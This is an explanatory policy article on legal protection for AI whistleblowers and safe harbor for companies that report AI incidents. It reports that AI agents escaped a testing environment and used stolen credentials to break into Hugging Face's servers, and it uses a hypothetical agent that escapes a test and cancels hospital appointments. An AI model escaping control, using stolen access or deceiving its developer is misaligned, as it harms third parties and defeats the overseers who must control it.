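# Protection for AI Whistleblowers and Safe Harbor for Companies That Report Incidents

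## The 2024 Right to Warn letter and the two kinds of protection

When an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, employees of the company that built it usually find out first, followed by management. Regulators and the public depend on one of these groups to tell them, but both groups have reasons to keep quiet. An employee who reports an incident outside the company risks being fired, being sued for breaching confidentiality, or losing company shares. A company that reports the same incident gives regulators grounds to penalize it and gives victims evidence to sue.

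A break-in in July 2026 shows that insiders can know about a risk before anyone else does. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a congressional letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026).

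The law can make reporting less risky for the employee, the company or both, but each needs a different kind of protection. Anti-retaliation law prohibits employers from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing a worker for a protected disclosure (a type of report that the law covers), and it gives the worker remedies if the employer does so anyway. For example, a nurse who is fired for telling health inspectors that a hospital reuses disposable needles can sue for reinstatement and lost wages.

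A safe harbor is a rule that spares a party some penalty or liability if it meets stated conditions. For AI companies, the condition under discussion is reporting an incident. Many tax offices have a similar rule for taxpayers who disclose undeclared income before an audit. These taxpayers still pay the tax and interest, but their fine is reduced or waived.

A use restriction gives the reporter less protection. It limits how others may use a submitted report against the reporter in enforcement or in court, but leaves liability for the incident in place. Suppose a surgeon makes a mistake and the hospital sends a candid account to a patient-safety body. The patient can still sue over the operation and win, but has to prove the mistake from medical records and witnesses because the hospital's account can't be used at trial.

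### The OpenAI exit agreements

The public dispute over AI whistleblowers began with individual employees and their exit paperwork. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on a non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. According to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, the agreement forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the ownership stake they had already earned. Piper wrote that this was likely worth millions of dollars.

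Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, about 85% of his family's net worth. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which left him free to criticize OpenAI, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement still barred him from disclosing what he knew.

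OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox report. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a post in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Altman also said he had not known about the provision, Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. The company then wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms.

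OpenAI never used the clause, but that is a limited defense. An employee deciding whether to sign could not know that the company would not enforce it, and the secrecy term kept people who had signed from sharing their experiences with each other.

### The letter and its four principles

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Ramana Kumar and ten others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME reported that eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

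The signatories reasoned from who holds the information. AI companies know things that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments, none to share it with civil society, and a financial interest in avoiding oversight. That left current and former employees among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed those employees to take their worries only to the company, which might be the very party ignoring them. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

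1. The company neither makes nor enforces agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and it does not punish such criticism by holding back equity or other benefits that the person has already earned.
2. The company provides a channel through which current and former employees can take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise, with anonymity that they can verify.
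3. The company supports open criticism and lets current and former employees raise concerns about its technology with those same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company does not retaliate against current or former employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The principle on open criticism would let a researcher say publicly that the company's safety tests are inadequate. The principle on publishing confidential information could also protect a researcher who released the test results themselves. It has no exception for trade secrets, and it is the most contested of the four.

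OpenAI's position illustrates the objection. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its current reporting policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It said current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure, and cited the technology's implications for US national security. The risk is real because a regulator can keep a report confidential, but nobody can withdraw a publication once competitors and hostile governments have read it. A record of how a model helped with a cyberattack is evidence of danger, but it may also show others how to carry out an attack. A leak does the same damage if the employee is wrong about the danger.

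The signatories anticipated some of this and built a concession into the principle. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. They wrote that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organization once one exists, but should keep the freedom to go to the public until then. A company worried about leaks can therefore make them less likely by creating such a process.

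The concession leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. A manager who hears a concern, weighs it and overrules it will think the process worked, while the employee who raised it may think it failed.

European law has a more precise version of the same idea. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has an appendix for the European Union that summarizes when a public disclosure may have legal protection. The person must have already reported the problem without appropriate action being taken within the legal time limit, or must reasonably believe that the danger to the public interest is imminent or manifest, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence. These conditions leave room for argument, but a court can apply them, which suggests that a limited right to go public is workable. They do not settle the matter for AI,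 because the European rules protect reports about breaches of EU law, and many of the signatories' worries were about legal conduct.

### The gap in whistleblower law

The same problem existed in the United States, and the signatories gave it as a reason for writing. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

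Most American employment is at will, which means that an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower statutes make exceptions, but to use one, a worker usually has to point to a law that the employer broke, or that the worker reasonably believed it broke. A bank clerk who reports falsified accounts can do that easily. But if an AI researcher in June 2024 had found that a new model gave useful help in making a dangerous pathogen, and managers had released it anyway, the researcher would have had little protection against dismissal for reporting this grave danger, because no federal statute required the company to hold the model back.

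Even where a statute applies, a worker can lose its protection by reporting to the wrong place. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, gives an example in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Under the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, cover employees only if they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An employee who goes to a manager first can therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the SEC. Legislators have since tried to close parts of the gap through the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress, and the employee provisions of California's SB 53.

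The signatories themselves asked companies to make voluntary commitments to individuals; they did not propose a statute. They also did not ask for safe harbor or any other measure that would make it less risky for a company to report its own incident. They saw companies as withholding information out of financial interest, so they sought ways to let individuals bypass management. None of the four principles helps a company that wants to disclose an incident but fears the legal consequences.

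### What the companies have changed since

OpenAI's agreements drew a second complaint in July 2024, when whistleblowers told the SEC that the agreements made workers waive their right to whistleblower awards and could have penalized them for taking concerns to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar reports to regulators, and a few months later it became the first leading AI company to publish its internal reporting policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The October 2024 version was three pages long.

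The January 2026 revision runs to thirteen. It treats AI safety concerns as a separate category from misconduct, so a worker need not allege that anyone broke a rule. Staff may report to government bodies without telling OpenAI first, or internally through an anonymous line that the company opened in April 2024. OpenAI defines retaliation broadly enough to include isolating a colleague or reducing their responsibilities. For misconduct reports, it aims to acknowledge receipt within two business days and, barring special circumstances, promises an update within 30 days of the report.

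AIWI judged this the most comprehensive policy at any leading AI company and found that it significantly or partially addressed eight of the group's thirteen recommendations. Its main reservation is that a company policy does not by itself create rights that a court will uphold, and that standard at-will clauses in employment contracts usually preserve management's discretion. AIWI also found no way for an employee to appeal the outcome, and no clear account of how independent the compliance team is from executives.

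Other developers have moved more slowly. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) appeared in November 2025, OpenAI had a public policy, Elon Musk's company xAI had only a non-public one, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy in December that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the officer in charge of those rules, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs.

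It is uncertain how safe such internal channels are. AIWI cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower program showing that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. Much of that is to be expected, since 75% of the program's successful whistleblowers also reported internally first. The gap between the two figures suggests that internal reporting carries extra risk, but it can't be used to measure that risk because the figures describe different groups of people. An employer can only retaliate against someone it has identified, which is why the signatories wanted anonymity that employees could verify.

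Some Google DeepMind employees in London still have contracts that bar them from criticizing Google even after they leave, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. Google says that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and that it has changed the terms for new hires. Employees want the clause removed from existing contracts too. Like critics of OpenAI's equity clause, they object that even an unenforced threat discourages people from speaking.

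OpenAI's policy faced a harder test in autumn 2026, when the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to ABC News, OpenAI said that they had violated its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

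The dispute does concern an area where OpenAI's policy offers less protection than the signatories wanted. The "outside authorities" to which staff may freely report are regulators, law enforcement and legislatures, but not the independent expert organizations that the signatories had named alongside regulators. Constantin reported that twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 29 October 2026 to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

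## How anti-retaliation law would protect AI employees

The controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that AI workers needed new legal protection, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the Senate as S. 1792. Neither that bill nor the House version, H.R. 3460, has become law.

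California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires frontier developers to be open about how they manage severe risks. Frontier developers are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law also added whistleblower rules to the state's labor code, where *California § 1107* (2025) defines catastrophic risk and *California § 1107.1* (2025) sets out employees' rights.

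| | Grassley's bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees and contractors of any employer | Employees of frontier developers, with wider rights for those who work on severe risks |
| What they may disclose | Security lapses that expose advanced AI to theft; violations of federal law; poor responses to a substantial and specific danger | Violations of law, including SB 53; dangers from a catastrophic risk |
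| To whom | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| What they must prove | The disclosure contributed to the punishment | The same |
| What they can win | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees, other remedies in state law |
| Forced arbitration | Banned | Allowed |

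### Who has protection

Grassley's bill defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a person for work. This covers companies of any size, whether they build AI or only use it, so a hospital technician who warns that a diagnostic AI is missing tumors could be protected. The bill excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors. It also protects former workers, because a company can still punish them, for example by persuading other firms not to hire them.

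SB 53 covers far fewer workplaces. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, though the number has probably grown as companies train larger models.

At those companies, section 1102.5 of the labor code, which predates SB 53 and applies to every industry, protects any employee who reports a violation of law. SB 53 also protects warnings about dangers that don't involve a violation of law, but only when they come from a "covered employee". Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone.

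A biologist who tests whether models help with weapons clearly counts as a covered employee, but a security engineer may not. LawAI notes that a broad reading of the term would cover anyone who helps guard a model against theft, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The argument for a restricted tier is that specialists make better-informed reports. But employees have to guess which tier they are in before they report a concern, and someone outside the safety team may be the one who sees managers overrule it.

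SB 53 as enacted also leaves out contractors, whom earlier drafts covered. LawAI considers this a serious omission because AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models and attack them to find weaknesses. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are an employee.

Neither text covers outsiders whom the developer doesn't pay, which Sayidali and colleagues call one of three major gaps in the federal proposals. Academics and staff of independent evaluators may test a model before release and discover that the company has misrepresented the model's safety, but the company can cut off their access. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose protecting anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

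Companies can reply that they must be able to exclude testers who break the rules, and Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to do so. Under retaliation law, an employer may already fire a whistleblower for misconduct if it would have done so without the report. Courts could apply the same test when a company cuts off a tester's access.

### What they may disclose

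Grassley's bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. For example, it would protect an engineer who reports that any employee can copy a leading model to a personal laptop. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would not fit this definition, because nobody stole the AI.

The bill also protects reports of an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second part covers dangers that aren't illegal, which addresses the main complaint of the Right to Warn signatories. Workers are protected if they reasonably believe that what they report fits one of the bill's definitions, even if they are mistaken.

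The test of substantial and specific danger comes from the law that protects federal government employees. Courts have interpreted it for three decades, and they consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. A researcher who reported that a model due for release next month had given testers working instructions for a nerve agent would probably pass the test, while one who told a senator that AI might one day escape human control would probably fail.

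Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond," which have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that with this wording, a whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that the employer handled it badly, and a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

The reasonable-belief standard makes this less of a problem, since the worker need not prove that the response was actually inadequate. The words also usefully exclude dangers that the company has already dealt with, perhaps by canceling a release. But an employee's first warning to a manager comes before the company has had a chance to respond, so the bill, read literally, might not protect the kind of report that companies most want employees to make. Deleting the words would solve this and lose little, because a danger that the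 company has removed is no longer substantial.

SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. If no one has broken a law, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a danger from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

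- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that a danger of 49 deaths would not meet the threshold, nor would a danger of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count, however large it is. By contrast, New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

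Luskin (2025) overstates the problem in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* by arguing that these qualifications make the law almost unusable. She treats the deaths and injuries in the definition of a critical safety incident as a threshold that each report must meet, but that definition only determines which jobs the law covers. An employee also doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe would happen. Still, casualties from a new technology are hard to estimate, and a cautious employee who can't tell whether a risk would hurt 20 people or 60 will probably stay silent.

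Reporting a violation is easier because employees don't have to estimate any deaths. They can report that a large developer has made misleading statements about catastrophic risk or ignored its own published safety framework. This may be the more useful half of SB 53. Grassley's bill is weaker here because it covers only violations of federal law, so an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protection.

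Under Grassley's bill, the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in could argue that the models posed a substantial and specific danger and that executives had not responded properly. Under SB 53, they would need reason to expect catastrophic harm, unless they could point to a violation, such as a broken promise in OpenAI's safety framework.

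### Where they may report

Both texts protect reports to managers as well as to the government, unlike the Dodd-Frank Act, which can leave people unprotected if they tell a manager first. Grassley's bill protects workers who report to any regulator or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports inside the company to a supervisor or anyone else the worker reasonably believes can investigate or act.

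SB 53 is less clear about who can receive a protected report. It lists the Attorney General, "a federal authority", managers, and covered employees who can investigate. LawAI notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and Luskin notes that the text doesn't specify whether "Attorney General" means the state or the federal one. LawAI assumes it means the state one and adds that this official has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. An employee could therefore be protected for reporting a grave danger without anyone acting on the report.

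Unlike Grassley's bill, SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

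LawAI warns that a company could often work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few people can use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel but is protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for that belief. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore follow the rules and still have no claim if a manager identified and punished them.

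Neither text explicitly protects disclosures to the press, the public or independent safety organizations. For example, the evaluator METR is not on either list, so neither text would by itself protect the communication that Korbak says OpenAI fired him for.

The short list of recipients helps keep trade secrets safe. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers Grassley's bill to SB 53 partly because it protects more people and more kinds of disclosure while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests. Gitau and colleagues would also protect workers who go public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious, but they would exclude classified information. These conditions resemble the European ones, and they would limit leaks while still giving workers a protected option when every authority ignores a warning.

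### What they must prove

Both texts use a standard that favors workers. Suppose a researcher warns a regulator about a model in March, and the company fires the researcher in May, citing missed deadlines. The researcher must show that the warning more likely than not contributed to the firing, even if there were other reasons. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the researcher for the missed deadlines anyway. Gitau and colleagues would also have the law presume retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, as another California law does.

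Grassley's bill requires workers to complain to the Department of Labor first. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not delayed it in bad faith, the worker may sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes this option as valuable because administrative cases often take a long time.

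The bill's deadlines could mislead workers. It allows lawsuits up to six years after the retaliation in some circumstances, but workers must first file a complaint with the Labor Department. That complaint follows the procedures of an aviation safety law, which gives workers only 90 days to file. Congress could remove the confusion by writing a longer deadline for the complaint into the bill.

Under SB 53, workers can go straight to court. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and the order stays in effect if the company appeals. The judge must also consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from speaking up. Grassley's bill has no provision of its own for such an order, and Gitau and colleagues recommend adding one. Speed is especially important for workers on employer-sponsored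 visas, who could lose the right to stay in the country long before they win a case.

### What they can win

A worker who wins under Grassley's bill gets their job back with the seniority they would have had, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal fees. SB 53 itself mentions only attorney's fees and court orders. Luskin objects that it does not spell out back pay or damages and expects more litigation as a result. But SB 53 preserves every other remedy in California law, and Luskin acknowledges that the state's courts already allow people to sue over dismissals that violate public policy.

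Government penalties are a weaker deterrent. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Grassley's bill has no fines. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue.

Neither text mentions equity, which Sayidali and colleagues identify as another gap. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data showing that the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer earning that much gets half their pay in equity and spends a year out of work after an illegal dismissal. Double back pay would come to about $1.1 million if the court counted the equity, but only about $557,000 if it didn't, which is no more than the engineer lost.

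The bill's broad language on damages might persuade a court to include equity in an award, but judges sometimes treat the value of shares in a private company as too speculative. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that expressly defines taking back equity as retaliation. Gitau and colleagues would also name equity in the back-pay clause. Both changes would be simple and would address the threat that Kokotajlo faced.

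### Contracts that discourage reports

Grassley's bill would prevent contracts from waiving a worker's rights and stop employers from forcing workers into private arbitration before they seek relief. Luskin criticizes SB 53 for allowing forced arbitration. California probably could not have banned it, because federal arbitration law overrides most state restrictions, so a ban would have to come from Congress.

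Sayidali and colleagues see a remaining gap in protection for employees who have not yet spoken. Grassley's bill would prevent a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower in court, but the threat of enforcement may still keep an employee silent, as with OpenAI's equity clause. They want Congress to copy an SEC rule that makes it illegal to impose such an agreement, even if it never silences anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal year 2024, and one led to an $18 million penalty.

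SB 53 already does part of this. It bars frontier developers from making or adopting any policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making protected disclosures, and it requires developers to tell those employees about their rights. A federal version could still allow ordinary confidentiality agreements, as long as each one made clear that workers may report dangers to the authorities.

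### How a similar law has worked

The closest precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at public companies. Like Grassley's bill, it requires workers to complain to the Labor Department first and lets them go to court after 180 days. Gitau and colleagues report that the department read the law so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that it also covers contractors' employees.

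These figures show that a narrow definition of who is protected can defeat a large share of claims before anyone considers whether the employer retaliated. SB 53 runs this risk because it is unclear which employees it covers. The risk is lower under Grassley's bill, although outside evaluators would probably face the same problem. The figures don't show that the law failed in general. They date from before the reforms, some of the dismissed claims may have been weak, and they don't count companies that decided not to retaliate because the law existed.

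### Where the federal proposals stand

In June 2025, more than 20 public interest groups urged Congress to pass Grassley's bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. The Senate had sent the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists no further progress.

Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons have also tried to add nearly identical protections to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. They submitted their amendment, SA 6115, on 24 June 2026, and it was one of more than 200 listed that day (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means senators could take it up later but had not voted on it.

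A third version is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It copies most of Grassley's text but defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law and drops the category of security vulnerabilities. It protects warnings about danger indirectly, by referring to the disclosures federal employees may make. This avoids the disputed wording about an employer's response, but courts would have to work out how rules written for civil servants apply to private companies.

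For three years, the same draft would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. California's general whistleblower law would survive, but SB 53's protections for covered employees might not. Employees could also lose the chance to report violations of SB 53 if its safety duties no longer applied. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups raised a similar objection to overriding state AI laws. Workers could instead report violations of the federal transparency duties that the draft would create, so the effect on them would depend on how much those duties covered.

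## How safe harbor would protect companies that report incidents

SB 53 and Grassley's bill are meant to protect workers. Neither protects a developer that reports its own incident.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, enters a hospital's booking system and cancels 200 appointments, and the developer reports this to a government agency. The law could protect the developer in six ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

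1. Confidential handling limits which officials may read the report, but they may still use it against the developer.
2. An exemption from public-records requests stops journalists, competitors and lawyers from getting the report from the agency. The hospital can still demand a copy from the developer if it sues.
3. A no-admission clause stops the hospital from treating the report as a confession. Under US medical-device rules, for example, a manufacturer's report of an injury is not necessarily an admission that the device caused it. The facts in the report can still count as evidence.
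4. A use restriction keeps the report out of court or enforcement proceedings, but not other evidence such as the agent's activity logs.
5. A reduced penalty lowers or cancels the government's fine, but the hospital can still sue for its losses.
6. Immunity from suit ends the hospital's claim, however strong its evidence is.

The order is only rough because these protections protect companies from different parties. A developer that worries more about regulators than about lawsuits from victims would prefer a reduced penalty to immunity from private suits.

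### How the cyber-incident law restricts the use of reports

Congress included several of these protections in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The act will require many companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. They will also have to report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

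The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* exempts reports from federal, state and local public-records laws. Submitting a report does not waive a company's trade secret protection or legal privilege. CISA must also remove the company's identity before sharing information from a report with the public or other infrastructure operators.

CIRCIA restricts how both regulators and courts can use the information companies report. Federal, state and local governments may not use information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" (CISA) to regulate or penalize a company. Because of the word "solely", a regulator that learns of the same attack from a customer can still act. The ban also does not apply if the regulator accepts reports to CISA as meeting its own reporting rules.

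In court, nobody can use the report as evidence or demand it during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. The same protection covers drafts and other records the company created only to prepare the report. The other side can still obtain server logs, internal emails and anything else created for another purpose.

CIRCIA also protects companies from lawsuits, but only those based solely on the fact that they submitted a report. A patient whose medical records were stolen can still sue the hospital over its poor security. According to Federal News Network commentary, complying with the rule could in theory still expose companies and their boards to liability.

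Companies that don't report risk losing some of this protection. CISA can subpoena a company it suspects of failing to report. If the response suggests grounds for a penalty or prosecution, CISA may pass the information to a regulator or the Attorney General, who may use it for that purpose.

The mandatory system has no track record yet. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule that puts the reporting duty into effect. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the text of the final rule was not public.

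### What SB 53 offers

California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), gives them 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

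Developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. But Cal OES, the state's emergency office, and the state Attorney General may each forward them to the Legislature, the Governor, state agencies or the federal government. In doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security, but the law does not restrict how the recipients use the reports.

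SB 53 offers the developer no other protection. It doesn't limit how a report can be used against the developer, reduce penalties or grant immunity, and it preserves all existing rights and remedies. If a report reveals that a large developer ignored its own safety framework, the Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million for that violation. Failing to report carries the same maximum fine for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

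The duty to report is also narrow. A loss of control or theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other reportable events are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. In the hospital example, the developer would probably have nothing to report unless a canceled appointment led to an injury.

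### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create a federal reporting duty with a shorter deadline and a wider scope. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to a new AI security official at the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

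Under the bill, loss of control and unauthorized access to model weights would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer in the hospital example might argue that it never lost control because it could have shut the agent down at any time. Still, the bill would cover many more near misses than SB 53 does.

The department would have to restrict the reports to people with a specific need to know. But state attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and those who did could sue developers that broke the bill's reporting rules. Frontier developers of any size could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

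The bill does not give a developer immunity for reporting an incident or restrict how the report can be used. Its only immunity clause protects independent verification organizations, the licensed outside reviewers that the largest developers would have to hire. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a reviewer only if the reviewer's willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The bill also exempts these reviewers' assessments, but not incident reports, from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA's general exemption for confidential business information might still protect parts of an incident report.

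| Protection for the reporting company | CIRCIA | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential handling | Yes | Yes, but officials may forward reports | Yes, but state attorneys general may receive reports |
| Exemption from public-records requests | Federal, state and local | State | None for incident reports |
| Use restriction | Yes | No | No |
| Reduced penalty | No | No | No |
| Immunity from suit | Only for the act of reporting | No | No |

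The bill would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the laws this clause is meant to block. State laws that apply to everyone would remain in force, so the hospital could still sue for negligence.

A developer might worry less about the fine than about the Secretary of Commerce's separate power under the bill to suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days and rest on a preliminary finding. An honest incident report could provide the basis for that finding, and losing the use of a leading model for six weeks could cost far more than $1 million.

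One reason not to copy CIRCIA's use restriction word for word is that an AI developer may be reporting that its own model is dangerous. CIRCIA mostly covers companies that criminals have attacked, so its drafters could keep regulators from using the reports without leaving a dangerous product in use. If the Secretary could not act on information that came only from an AI developer's report, the government might know about an imminent catastrophe and be unable to stop it. A restriction for AI would need an exception for emergency orders, even if it kept the report out of proceedings over fines and damages.

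### Immunity and antitrust relief in other proposals

The RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity in return for disclosing information about their products, rather than for reporting incidents. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), clients could not sue a developer over errors that its AI made while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve them. Before releasing the product, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, test results and limitations, and a model specification, from which it could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. The developer would also have to tell professionals how the product is known to fail.

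Suppose a radiologist relies on an AI tool that misses a tumor. If the tool's developer had published the documents and had not been reckless, the patient could still sue the radiologist, but not the developer.

The bill encourages one kind of disclosure after release. A developer that discovers a new and material way the product fails has 30 days to update its documents, or it loses immunity for later harm that the missing update causes. This would reward a developer for warning users about a recurring fault, but it would not protect the developer in the hospital example, because no professional was using the agent to serve a client.

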